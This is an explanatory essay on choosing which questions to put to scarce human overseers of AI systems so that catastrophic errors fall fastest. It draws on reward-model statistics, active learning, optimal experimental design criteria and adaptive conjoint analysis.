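# Choosing which questions to ask human overseers to reduce catastrophic misbehavior fastest

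## The problem of few human answers and many machine decisions

People who supervise an AI system can judge only a small part of what it does, so some procedure has to choose which part they see. If a system makes 100,000 decisions a day and one person has time to judge ten of them, the other 99,990 go ahead unseen. *Active learning for opaque, powerful predictors*, a note by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on the explanatory website Arbital, describes a harsher case in which there are 100,000 questions a day, a human answers only one, and a single unacceptable prediction makes it a bad day.

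Some companies already work at ratios of this kind. In February 2026 Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had about 70 remote-assistance staff on duty worldwide at any time, for 3,000 vehicles that drove over four million miles a week (*Advice, not control*, 2026). That is about 340 miles of driving per hour for each person on duty. The staff answer requests for information from the driving software rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their advice.

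An overseer is a person whose answers train, correct or approve an AI system, and a query is one question to an overseer. The query budget is the number of answers, or hours of attention, that overseers can give. The learner is the system that uses their answers to predict what people want. A selection rule is the formula or procedure that picks the next query from the candidates. The problem is to find the rule that prevents the most severe harm for a given budget.

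### How human judgments train a reward model

Developers of language models commonly collect human judgments as comparisons, because people often find it easier to choose between two responses than to write an ideal one. An overseer reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

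Something has to connect scores to choices. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give the standard formula, the logistic choice model (also known as the Bradley-Terry model). If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(overseer prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

With equal scores, the probability that an overseer chooses A is 50%. A lead of 1 point for A raises it to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 5 to 99.3%. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to give the chance that one beats the other. Training searches for the scores that make the overseers' actual choices most probable. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every score doesn't change them.

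The curve flattens at both ends, so a lead of 5 and a lead of 50 predict nearly the same choices. This can make it hard to tell severe harm from minor faults. A rude reply and a reply that talks someone into wiping a database may both lose to a decent one 99 times in 100, and those comparisons would reveal very little about how much worse the database reply is than the rude one.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software on simulated robot tasks and Atari games using a small number of human comparisons. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better clip, taking three to five seconds per query. The software learned most of the tasks with between 30 minutes and five hours of human time per task and feedback on less than 1% of its interactions with the environment. The team also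 altered the logistic formula to assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. This assumption caps predicted preferences at 95%.

### Active learning and conjoint analysis

When people give feedback on only 1% of interactions, that 1% has to be chosen somehow. In active learning, a branch of machine learning, the learner's own calculations determine which examples people label. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2010) describes the usual cycle. The learner starts with a few labeled examples and a large unlabeled pool. A selection rule picks an example from the pool, a person labels it, the learner retrains on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. In a toy problem with 400 points from two overlapping clouds, a classifier reached 70% accuracy with 30 randomly chosen labels and 90% with 30 labels chosen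 near its own dividing line. The gap was smaller on real text, newsgroup posts about baseball or hockey, where 30 labels gave 81% accuracy when chosen this way and 73% when chosen at random.

The rule behind these gains is uncertainty sampling, which Lewis and Gale (1994) tested on newswire headlines in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*. Their classifier estimated the probability that each of 319,463 headlines belonged to a category, and people labeled the headlines with probabilities nearest 0.5. Each category contained only 7 to 49 of every 10,000 headlines, and the method cut the number of labels needed to reach a given level of performance by up to 500-fold. But every run began with three known members of the category. Lewis and Gale noted that without a starting classifier, finding a first example may take a long stretch of random sampling. An overseer looking for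 a kind of disaster that has never happened has no examples to start from.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, apply the same idea to reward models: pairs of responses with nearly tied scores are the most ambiguous, so querying them is informative. Under the logistic formula, if the current scores give A a 99% chance of being preferred, the overseer will almost certainly choose A and the scores will hardly change, whereas at 50% either answer will change them. Statisticians have turned this idea into efficiency criteria, which are single numbers that measure how precisely a set of questions determines the unknown values.

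Marketers faced the same shortage of answers well before there were language models to train. A company designing a product wants to know how much buyers value each feature, but people are not good at saying so directly. Conjoint analysis is a survey method that infers those values from choices between whole products. The value a respondent attaches to one level of a feature, such as a particular price or course length, is called a partworth, and the value of a product is the sum of its partworths. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2003), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, applied the method to executive education at a university. Their 354 respondents chose among four program profiles at a time, which varied on eight features. With only three levels per feature, there would be 6,561 possible programs. Each respondent will answer only a small fraction of the possible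 comparisons, so Toubia and colleagues built a method that uses a respondent's earlier answers to choose their next question.

Learning what executives want from a university program closely resembles overseeing AI, except that mistakes do less harm. A university that misjudges what executives want fills fewer seats and can redesign the program the next year.

### What counts as a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means an error so severe or irreversible that later good performance cannot make up for it. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use the word for any irreparable harm, including serious medical errors, the crash of a robotic vehicle, and attacks on critical infrastructure. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe by our tolerance rather than by its size, as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen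 even once.

High accuracy is compatible with frequent catastrophe. Here are two invented systems, each making 100,000 decisions a day:

| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 99.99% | 99.9% |
| Errors per year | 3,650 | 36,500 |
| Share of errors that are catastrophic | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected catastrophes | 3.65 per year | 1 in 27 years |

System A makes a tenth as many errors as the other system but causes a hundred times as many catastrophes. Its chance of a catastrophe on any one day is about 1%, so its chance of getting through a year without one is 0.99^365, which is under 3%. Plaut and colleagues' objective likewise multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, whereas ordinary learning theory adds up payoffs, which lets good days offset bad ones.

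An overseer who judges ten of System A's decisions a day, picked at random, will find an error of any kind about once in 1,000 days and a catastrophic one about once in 2,700 years. Reducing all errors alike would also be hard, because System A's accuracy would have to reach about 99.99997% to bring it down to one catastrophe per century. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* makes the general point that training for average performance can fail to control the probability of rare events that cause significant harm. Choosing queries well might remove the few dangerous errors without first removing the thousands of harmless ones.

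### Two uses of a query

An overseer's answer can teach the learner or stop a particular action, or both. The comparisons in Christiano and colleagues' work only taught the learner, since nobody acted on the clip that lost. *Learning with catastrophes* assumes that severe harm also has to be prevented through teaching. In its model, a judge can label any sequence of observations and actions as catastrophic during training, including made-up sequences before the system has done anything. Once the system is operating, there is no time to consult the judge before it acts.

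Other systems escalate, meaning they send an action to a human and wait for a decision before running it. Claude Code, a programming agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), developers face dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day from such prompts. Users approve 97% of them, so about three prompts in 100 stop an action. Plaut and colleagues' agent uses its mentor's answers both ways, taking the mentor's action on the spot and keeping the answer for similar cases later.

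Ranking questions by how much harm they prevent immediately can give the opposite order from ranking them by how much they teach the learner. Suppose the learner estimates that a command has a 1% chance of irreversibly deleting data worth $1 million. Asking an overseer who would reliably notice the problem saves $10,000 on average, but the answer will be "go ahead" 99 times in 100 and will teach the learner almost nothing. Now suppose the learner cannot predict which of two phrasings customers prefer, and the wrong one costs a dollar. Asking saves at most 50 cents on that message, but the answer may apply to thousands of later ones. A rule that selects questions for what they teach will choose the phrasing question over the one about the deletion.

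### The usual argument for asking where the learner is least certain

The usual argument is that human answers are scarce and unpredictable answers teach the most, so the learner should ask about the cases where its probability is nearest 50%. If the goal is to reduce catastrophes quickly, this argument depends on five premises, which the following sections test.

1. *The learner's uncertainty shows where it errs.* Since nobody has labeled the pool, the classifier itself has to supply the guess about which examples it gets wrong, as Lewis and Gale observed, and they listed underestimation of true uncertainty among the failings of relying on a single classifier. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward predictors on different samples of the answers and queried the pairs on which the predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it made performance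 worse. Waymo's arrangement depends on something similar, because a car whose software misreads a street without registering any doubt will presumably send no request.

2. *All errors cost about the same.* Lewis and Gale scored their classifiers with a penalty of 1 for either kind of mistake. Zhao and Jun set out to get the order right in every pair, which makes a near-tie count as much as a lopsided pair, even though by the reward model's own scores the wrong choice in a true near-tie loses almost nothing. Plaut and colleagues find the assumption almost everywhere: nearly all of learning theory takes it, openly or tacitly, that no single mistake is too costly. Against this, Anthropic graded the harm done in coding sessions from 0, for something like overwriting a scratch file, to 10, for something like leaking a company's entire source code.

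3. *Answers are equally reliable whichever question is asked.* The logistic formula already allows for noise, and it predicts near-random answers to near-tied questions. The premise is that one curve, with one amount of noise, fits every question. Liu and colleagues describe models that drop it by multiplying the score difference by a reliability factor. In the simplest of these each overseer has one fixed factor, but the same person may be dependable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* adds the wording of the question as a source of trouble, since different ways of asking interact with people's biases and produce better or worse answers. If hard questions draw worse answers than the curve predicts, a rule that seeks out hard questions collects the worst data available.

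4. *Earlier questions do not change later answers.* In the cycle that Settles describes, each new label simply joins the labeled set, and the learner proceeds as if the order had left no trace. The standard fitting procedure likewise treats every answer as depending only on the two responses on the screen. The contractors of Christiano and colleagues each judged hundreds or thousands of pairs for a task, which is a lot of opportunity to get tired, or to drift in what they counted as good.

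5. *A few answers generalize to the cases not asked about.* With ten answers for 100,000 decisions, each answer has to speak for 10,000 cases. Plaut and colleagues state the requirement exactly, under the name local generalization: if the agent applies what the mentor did in one situation to another, the extra chance of catastrophe is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. This is reasonable for situations that resemble each other in the ways that matter. Christiano's note on Arbital describes a case where it would fail, a large set of equally plausible models, each of which makes exactly one odd prediction. An answer about any other question then reveals nothing about the one that goes wrong.

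## How the information in a question is measured

The usual argument says that unpredictable answers teach the most. To check this, one needs a measure of how much an answer teaches.

### The information in one comparison

Suppose a reward model represents each response as a list of features and scores it by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. In language models, the features are thousands of numbers from inside the network. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 for LLaMA 7B. The learner has to find the weights, which are like the partworths in conjoint analysis.

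Let w be the list of weights and d the list of differences between A's features and B's. A's lead in score is then w·d, which the logistic formula converts into p, the probability that the overseer picks A. Let y be 1 if the overseer picks A and 0 if the overseer picks B. To fit the weights, the learner adjusts them in the direction that makes the actual answer more probable. The adjustment is (y − p)d. When p = 0.99, this is 0.01d if the overseer picks A, as expected, and −0.99d in the rare case that the overseer picks B.

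Fisher information, the standard measure in statistics, is the average square of this nudge:

information from one comparison = p(1 − p) × d dᵀ

The factor p(1 − p) is the average of (y − p)², which equals (1 − p)² with probability p and p² with probability 1 − p. The factor d dᵀ is an outer product, a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the i-th difference times the j-th. If the responses differ only in the first feature, so that d = (1, 0), only the entry for the first weight is nonzero, and the answer gives no information about the second weight. If d = (1, 1), all four entries are 1, and the answer gives information only about the sum of the two weights.

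Information from separate answers adds up. The inverse of the total approximates the variances of the estimated weights, but the approximation is good only when there are many answers.

For a given difference d, then, the information depends on p alone:

| Probability of the likelier answer | p(1 − p) |
| --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 |

A question with even odds gives about as much information as 25 questions with 99-to-1 odds. This is because p(1 − p) is also the slope of the logistic curve, which is steepest in the middle. A small change in the weights shifts the answers most when the overseer is equally likely to give either one, so those answers give the most information about the weights. Toubia and colleagues also favor even odds, a rule they call choice balance, but for a different reason. If answers contain no errors, each one rules out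 part of the range of possible partworths. An even split always leaves half the range, whereas a 90-to-10 split leaves 82% of it on average (0.9² + 0.1²).

But even odds alone do not make a comparison informative. *The semi-algebraic geometry of saturated optimal designs for the Bradley-Terry model* (2019) points out that comparing an alternative with itself carries no information, since d is zero even though the odds are exactly even. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) therefore look for pairs that differ widely in their features and still have uncertain outcomes.

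These two aims can conflict. With a single feature whose true weight is 1, the overseer picks the better of two responses 73% of the time if they differ by 1 unit, and the information is 0.20. At 2.4 units the overseer picks the better one 92% of the time, but the information reaches its maximum of 0.44 because d² has grown faster than p(1 − p) has shrunk. At 5 units the information falls to 0.17. Choosing the question with p nearest 0.5 is therefore the right rule only among questions with equally large feature differences. A learner that applies it to all questions will favor pairs of nearly identical responses.

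### Entropy and expected information gain

Fisher information describes how precisely an answer locates the weights near some assumed value. Information theory starts instead from entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. The entropy of a two-way answer, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy of an answer with two possible values is 1 bit when the probability of one value is 0.5, 0.47 bits when it is 0.9 and 0.08 bits when it is 0.99. Shen and colleagues note that uncertainty sampling with two possible answers is the same as choosing the question with the highest entropy.

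High entropy can have two quite different causes, however. The learner may not know what the overseer thinks, or it may know perfectly well that people are split. The expected information gain, which the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956, separates the two. It is the entropy of the learner's beliefs about the weights before the question, minus their average entropy after the answer. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, a survey, show that one can compute the same quantity from the answers:

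expected information gain = entropy of the predicted answer − average entropy the answer would have if the weights were known

Suppose a learner thinks it equally likely that overseers approve of a certain action 99% of the time and that they approve of it 1% of the time. It then predicts approval and disapproval with equal probability, so the predicted answer has an entropy of 1 bit. If the learner knew which case held, only 0.08 bits would remain, so the question is expected to provide 0.92 bits of information. Suppose instead that the learner is sure overseers split 50-50 on some point of style. The predicted answer again has an entropy of 1 bit, but the learner already knows how overseers split, so the question provides no information about them. Uncertainty sampling would rank the two questions equally because it uses only the entropy of the predicted answer.

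Fisher information ranks these two questions in the wrong order. In the approval case, p is either 0.99 or 0.01, so p(1 − p) is 0.0099 either way, compared with 0.25 for the point of style. Fisher information measures how well an answer refines an estimate that is already roughly right, but the learner in the approval case needs to choose between two estimates that are far apart.

### Four criteria for a set of questions

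With thousands of weights, the total information M is a large table. An efficiency criterion reduces it to one number. The statistician Jack Kiefer named these criteria with letters in the 1950s. In the definitions below, which follow Huan and colleagues, M⁻¹ is the inverse of M (roughly, the variances and covariances of the estimates) and k is the number of weights.

| Criterion | What it measures | Formula |
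| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Overall volume of uncertainty about all the weights | Maximize det(M) |
| A | Average variance of the weights | Minimize trace(M⁻¹) / k |
| G | Largest variance of any prediction, over the responses x of interest | Minimize the maximum over x of xᵀM⁻¹x |
| c | Variance of one chosen combination of weights, c | Minimize cᵀM⁻¹c |

With two weights, the values that fit the answers reasonably well form an ellipse, and with more weights, they form a higher-dimensional version of one. The volume of this region shrinks as the determinant, det(M), grows. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the diagonal entries of M⁻¹ are the variances of the individual weights.

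Huan and colleagues show that in linear models with bell-shaped errors and beliefs, maximizing expected information gain is the same as maximizing a version of D that counts prior knowledge as information. Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that in linear models, the best design for D is also the best for G if the designer may divide the questions in any proportions.

### A routine feature and a hazard feature

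For example, a learner might have two weights to estimate, one for a routine feature, such as how formal a reply is, and one for a hazard feature, such as whether a command deletes data that has no backup. Each question weighs a one-unit change in one feature against a benefit of known value, chosen so that both answers are equally likely. Each answer therefore adds 0.25 to the information on that feature's weight. After four routine questions and eight hazard questions, the learner has information of 1 on the routine weight and 2 on the hazard weight, and must choose what to ask next.

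| | Now | After a routine question | After a hazard question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information (routine, hazard) | 1, 2 | 1.25, 2 | 1, 2.25 |
| D: determinant (higher is better) | 2 | **2.5** | 2.25 |
| A: average variance (lower is better) | 0.75 | **0.65** | 0.72 |
| G: largest variance (lower is better) | 1 | **0.8** | 1 |
| c: variance of the hazard weight (lower is better) | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.444** |

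The routine question scores better on the D, A and G criteria, with G applied to predictions about one feature at a time. The learner knows less about the routine feature, so an answer about it removes more uncertainty, and none of these three formulas includes what the features do. The hazard question scores better on the c criterion when c measures the variance of the hazard weight, because the routine question leaves that variance at 0.5.

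The gap widens if the choice is repeated. D would select the routine feature for the next four questions and then alternate between the two features. After ten questions the variance of the hazard weight would be 0.36, compared with 0.22 if all ten had been about the hazard. The gap would be larger with more features. If there were 100 features that the learner knew equally little about, and each question concerned one feature, D would select the hazard for only one question in 100. Real comparisons involve many features at once, which should narrow the gap but is unlikely to eliminate it.

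One compromise is to keep the A criterion but weight each variance by how much harm an error would do. In the example, the routine question lowers its variance by 0.2 and the hazard question by 0.056, so the hazard question becomes the better choice once an error about the hazard is more than 3.6 times as harmful as a routine error. In the long run, the best number of questions of each type is proportional to the square root of that harm. If hazard errors are 1,000 times as harmful, the learner should ask roughly 32 hazard questions for every routine one.

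This kind of adjustment doesn't work with D. As Huan and colleagues explain, rescaling the weights never changes which design is best under D, but it can change which is best under A. If the learner recorded the hazard in units twice as large, the weight per unit would double and its variance would quadruple. The hazard question would then be best under A, while the routine one would still be best under D. Statisticians consider this a virtue of D, since an arbitrary choice of units shouldn't decide an experiment. But it also means that making the hazard weight larger to signal that it matters more has no effect on a D-optimal rule.

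### Efficient for estimating what?

Marketing researchers have faced the same problem. Toubia and Hauser (2007), in *On Managerially Efficient Experimental Designs*, considered an electronics manufacturer deciding whether to add each of five features to a device. Their starting survey design was the best possible on D, A and G. However, the manufacturer needed to know whether buyers valued each feature above the $16.50 it would cost, which depends on the feature's partworth minus a third of the partworth of a $50 price cut. Under the starting design, the average variance of the estimates was about 10% higher for those five differences than for the partworths. A new design cut the variance for the differences by 9.8% by using prices closer to the cost of the features rather than extreme prices. It measured the value of price itself less precisely, but the tradeoff was worthwhile.

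A ten percent gain is small. Toubia and Hauser estimate that it is worth about $13,500 in a study of 300 hard-to-find respondents, and they report gains of up to 30% in realistic examples. But in their main example, all five decisions mattered equally and every partworth affected at least one of them. An overseer worried about one severe hazard among thousands of features is much further than that example from the situation that D and A suit.

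Scarpa and Rose (2008), in *Design efficiency for non-market valuation with choice modelling*, make a similar case for surveys that put a money value on things nobody sells, such as the effects of public policies. These surveys aim to estimate what people would pay, so Scarpa and Rose recommend judging designs by the variance of that estimate. They observe that researchers much more often report how precisely a design estimates all the coefficients, or how evenly balanced its choices are.

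Expected information gain has the same ambiguity, since it can be calculated for everything unknown or for one quantity. Huan and colleagues illustrate this with a substance that spreads from an unknown source and drifts toward one corner of a square, where a single sensor will measure its concentration once. The best places to put the sensor for locating the source form a ring near the center of the square. The best places for predicting the later concentration at one spot are markedly different, and they depend on which spot is chosen.

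Questions are therefore efficient only relative to what they are supposed to estimate. Shen and colleagues prefer D for reward models partly because it does not require anyone to specify which predictions matter. Their tests did not require this either, since they scored how well the reward model ranked responses overall. But when the goal is to prevent catastrophes, specifying which predictions matter is most of the task.

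The c criterion requires someone to name the hazard in advance and a reward model with features that represent it. It also measures precision rather than harm, unlike criteria based on losses, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst x% of cases for a stated x.

### The best question depends on the answers

All four criteria are difficult to use because they contain p, which depends on the weights that the questions are supposed to reveal. Ordinary linear regression doesn't have this problem, because the information depends only on d. *Design Issues for Generalized Linear Models* (Khuri, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2006) calls it the design dependence problem and describes it as largely unresolved.

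If the learner misjudges p, its questions can yield much less information than it expected. For example, if it planned the eight hazard questions above assuming even odds, but overseers actually choose the safe option 99 times in 100, the eight answers would add 0.08 to the information instead of 2.

A common way around this problem is to treat all choices as equally likely when designing questions, which Toubia and colleagues note is frequent in conjoint research. Under that assumption, p(1 − p) is the same for every question and doesn't affect the comparison, so the logistic problem turns into the linear one, as *Optimal 2^K Paired Comparison Designs for Third-Order Interactions* (2019) explains. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) likewise choose queries by a determinant built from feature differences alone. The drawback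 is that a question with a predictable answer counts as much as one that could go either way.

Conjoint researchers can get a better guess at the weights, which they call partworths, from pretests or managers' judgment. They then swap feature levels between profiles until the design stops improving. Alternatively, the designer can put a prior (a probability distribution) over the possible weights and choose the questions that do best on average across it.

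Using a prior instead of a single best guess can improve a design only slightly. In *On the robustness of locally D-optimal designs under parameter uncertainty*, Idais (2026) computed the difference for logistic regression with one factor and two unknown parameters, each guessed to be 3. When the prior kept the parameters mostly between 2 and 4, the design based on the guess was over 99.99% as efficient as the best one. With priors about five times as wide, it was still 93% to 94% as efficient, so it would need six to eight extra observations per 100. But every prior was centered on the guess, so these figures show only the efficiency lost to uncertainty about the parameters. A guess that is off in a consistent direction could reduce efficiency far more.

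The designer can also plan for the worst case by choosing the questions that are most informative under the least favorable weights. This seems suited to catastrophes, but Huan and colleagues warn that the optimization is difficult. Under the logistic formula, it also requires a firm limit on the size of the weights. Without one, the worst case for any question is a set of weights that makes the answer so predictable that it carries almost no information.

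Most methods for language models instead update as answers come in. Shen and colleagues plug in the latest reward model's estimate of p before each batch of questions, and one version of their rule also includes the information from earlier batches. Polyhedral question design in conjoint analysis also updates after every answer, but it doesn't need an estimate of p from the logistic formula.

Updating works as long as the learner asks the questions that would correct it. Suppose a learner is 90% sure that overseers would approve a certain kind of deletion 99 times in 100, and thinks there is a 10% chance that they would reject it 99 times in 100. Fisher information at the learner's best guess is p(1 − p) = 0.0099, where p is the probability of approval, so the question ranks near the bottom and the learner never gets the answer that would show its mistake. Averaging Fisher information over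 the learner's beliefs doesn't help, because it is 0.0099 in both cases. Expected information gain works better here. It is 0.41 bits for this question, though calculating it requires working out what the learner would believe after each possible answer. It also depends on the learner having some initial doubt. If the learner gave the second possibility only a 0.1% chance, the expected gain would fall to 0.006 bits, no matter how much data the deletion would destroy.

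## Adapting each question to earlier answers in conjoint analysis

Since the 1980s, conjoint researchers have used people's earlier answers to choose which questions to ask them next, and their experiments give some idea of when this helps.

### From one questionnaire for everyone to one for each person

Early conjoint surveys asked people to rate whole products. *From Prompts to Preferences* (2026) describes how researchers gradually moved to having respondents choose among several products, which is closer to what buyers do. The simplest surveys gave every respondent the same questions, often from an orthogonal design, in which each feature varies independently of the others. Toubia and colleagues note that these designs are optimal only when all partworths are zero, meaning that respondents don't care about any of the features.

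Adaptive Conjoint Analysis, a program that Richard Johnson of Sawtooth Software described in 1987, used a respondent's earlier answers to choose each question. The respondent saw two products of roughly equal appeal and said how strongly they preferred one of them. In *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, Toubia, Simester and Hauser (2002) knew of no other published method that adapted its questions to each respondent.

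Joel Huber and Klaus Zwerina (1996) and Neeraj Arora and Huber (2001) instead tuned one questionnaire to the average partworths from a pretest. This works less well when people differ. Suppose half of buyers would pay at most $20 for a better camera and the other half at most $80. Asking whether they would pay $50 splits buyers evenly, but each buyer's answer is predictable once earlier answers show which half they are in.

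The 2002 paper introduced an adaptive method for ratings. An error-free rating gives the exact difference in value between two products, so each answer reduces the dimension of the set of possible partworths by one. With 20 partworths, 12 ratings leave an eight-dimensional set. In the 2003 version, Toubia, Simester and colleagues compared question designs using 330 people, who each received $100 and could spend part of it on a laptop bag. Their purchases supported the adaptive questions. In simulations, adaptive questions did best or tied for best when there were few questions, but fixed designs sometimes did better when there were many.

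### The polyhedral method step by step

A choice reveals less than a rating, because it shows only which product the respondent prefers. The choice-based version of the method, which Toubia and colleagues used in the executive education study, therefore works by elimination:

1. Take every combination of partworths that is consistent with the respondent's answers so far. With two features this region is a polygon, and with more features it is a polyhedron.
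2. Find the region's analytic center, the point where the product of the distances to all the boundaries is largest. This is the current estimate.
3. Find the region's longest axis, the direction in which the partworths are least certain. Finding it exactly takes too long when there are many features, so the method uses the longest axis of an ellipsoid that approximates the region.
4. Follow this axis from the center to the boundary in both directions. The two endpoints represent two imaginary respondents who fit all the answers so far but disagree as much as possible along the axis.
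5. For each imaginary respondent, find the best product within a fixed budget. The method prices each feature at its value at the center, so a respondent at the center would be almost indifferent between the two products.
6. Show the real respondent both products and discard the part of the region that is inconsistent with the choice.

With four products per question, as in the executive study, the method uses the two longest axes and their four endpoints.

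For example, suppose that a phone buyer values a better camera at between $0 and $100 and a longer-lasting battery at between $0 and $60. The region is a rectangle centered at $50 for the camera and $30 for the battery, and its longest axis runs along the camera's value. A buyer at one end of this axis would pay $50 for the better camera and a buyer at the other end would not, so the first question is whether the buyer would pay an extra $50 for it. The actual buyer says yes, which narrows the camera's value to between $50 and $100. The longest axis now runs along the battery's value, which still has a $60 range, so the second question is whether the buyer would pay an extra $30 for the longer-lasting battery, and the buyer says no.

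| | Camera's value | Battery's value | Area of region |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | $0–100 | $0–60 | 6,000 |
| After the buyer accepts the camera at $50 | $50–100 | $0–60 | 3,000 |
| After the buyer declines the battery at $30 | $50–100 | $0–30 | 1,500 |

Two answers have removed three quarters of the possibilities, and the new estimate is $75 for the camera and $15 for the battery. This example assumes the value of a dollar is known. In a real survey, price is usually another feature with its own partworth, and the available feature levels rarely allow a cut exactly where the method specifies.

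Toubia and colleagues chose these steps to meet four criteria:

- *Nondominance.* Neither product should be better in every respect. Every buyer would take the better camera if it were free, so offering it for nothing would reveal nothing.
- *Feasibility.* Every possible answer should rule something out. If the first question offered the camera for $120, a refusal would leave the whole region intact.
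- *Choice balance.* The answers should be about equally likely, as they are when the first question prices the camera at $50.
- *Symmetry.* The remaining region should not be long and thin. Asking about the battery first would also have halved the area, but it would have left the camera's value uncertain by $100 and the battery's by $30.

### Simulated respondents and real executives

To find out when adaptation helps, Toubia and colleagues simulated respondents who each answered 16 questions. Each question offered four products, described by four features with four levels each. The researchers compared random questions, an orthogonal design, a design tuned on a pretest, and polyhedral questions. They also varied how accurately respondents answered and how much their tastes differed. If two products were identical except that one had the best level of a feature and the other had the worst,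 an average respondent would choose the better product 73% of the time in the low-accuracy condition and 99.8% of the time in the high-accuracy condition.

They estimated the partworths in two ways. One used only the analytic center of each respondent's own region, and the other was hierarchical Bayes, which estimates everyone's partworths together and pulls each person's toward the average. The table gives the typical error of the hierarchical Bayes estimates as a fraction of the average size of a partworth. Bold marks the best design and any that tied with it statistically.

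| Respondents | Random | Orthogonal | Tuned on pretest | Polyhedral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate, varied tastes | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 | **0.570** |
| Accurate, similar tastes | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 | **0.418** |
| Error-prone, varied tastes | **0.892** | 0.904 | **0.883** | 0.928 |
| Error-prone, similar tastes | 1.027 | **0.964** | 1.018 | 1.033 |

Polyhedral questions gave the lowest error when respondents were accurate and the highest when they were error-prone. Even with accurate respondents, the error was only 4% to 6% lower than with random questions. The reduction was about a third when preferences were estimated with the analytic center, which uses only the respondent's own answers, instead of hierarchical Bayes. Toubia and colleagues suggest that random questions did well with hierarchical Bayes partly because giving people different questions reveals more about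 the population as a whole. The choice of question seems to matter much more when each person's preferences are estimated from their own answers alone.

The method also worked in practice in the study of 354 executives. Each respondent answered 12 questions, and 95% of those who started this part of the survey finished it. Choice balance held almost exactly, since an estimate based on a respondent's first few answers predicted about a quarter of the later choices, as it should with four equally likely options. The university used the results to redesign its program. But its managers wanted a single question-design method, so the study couldn't show whether polyhedral questions gave better estimates than others. The simulations don't settle this either, because the accuracy of the executives' answers, averaged over features, fell between the two simulated conditions.

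### How one wrong answer excludes the truth

The polyhedral method treats every answer as correct when it chooses the next question. Suppose the phone buyer would pay only $20 for the camera but clicks the wrong phone on the first question. The method then discards every value below $50, including the true one. If the buyer answers every later question correctly, they will refuse the camera at $75, then $62.50, then $56.25, and the estimate will approach $50 but never go below it.

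Later answers will not reveal the mistake. The method only asks questions that divide the remaining region, so either answer is consistent with some of the remaining values. In the executive study, the analytic center fitted all 12 answers of every respondent, but the method guarantees this fit, so it doesn't show whether the answers were right.

If each answer has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that 12 in a row are right is 28%. Many errors will do little damage, because people are most likely to err when two options are nearly tied, and such an error leaves the true value just outside the region. An error on a question with an obvious answer can exclude the true value by a wide margin, and an error on an early question excludes it for the rest of the survey.

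### Allowing for wrong answers

In *Probabilistic Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) keep the region that would otherwise be discarded and give it a lower probability. They assume the respondent picks the best product with a fixed probability, which they estimate from a pretest. If this probability is 90%, the wrong click leaves a 10% chance that the camera is worth less than $50.

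The next question offers the camera for $70 rather than $75, because the estimate now averages the center of the smaller region with the center of the whole range. It takes three correct answers to outweigh one wrong one. If the buyer refuses at $70 and then at the next two estimates, $58 and $51, Bayes' rule raises the probability that the camera is worth less than $50 from 10% to 19%, then 36%, then 74%.

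The method needs more computing time with each question because it has to consider every subset of the answers so far that might be correct. The number of regions doubles with each answer and reaches 65,536 after 16 questions. The researchers therefore kept only the most probable regions, as many as they could process in one second.

In simulations with eight questions, allowing for errors in respondents' answers was never worse than the original method and was significantly better in 9 of 16 conditions. With error-prone respondents of similar tastes, where the original had done worst, it cut the error in the hierarchical Bayes estimates from 0.630 to 0.612. The orthogonal design still did slightly better, at 0.604. Adding prior knowledge of the population's tastes reduced the error to 0.595, level with the fixed designs. These simulations assumed perfect pretest information, which no real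 survey has.

Toubia, Hauser and Garcia also ran a field experiment with 2,255 wine enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each respondent answered two sets of questions designed with different methods. They then ranked six cases of wine, and most had a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case they ranked highly. The table gives the average correlation between the predicted and actual rankings.

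| Comparison | Adaptive questions | Fixed questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original polyhedral against orthogonal (Australia and New Zealand) | 0.468 | 0.430 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral against tuned on pretest (Australia and New Zealand) | 0.483 | 0.449 |
| Probabilistic polyhedral against tuned on pretest (United States) | 0.300 | 0.293 |

Adaptive questions did better in all three rows, but the differences were small and the overall comparisons narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two polyhedral methods can be compared directly only because a programming error assigned both to 204 Australians. The probabilistic version did better, but not significantly.

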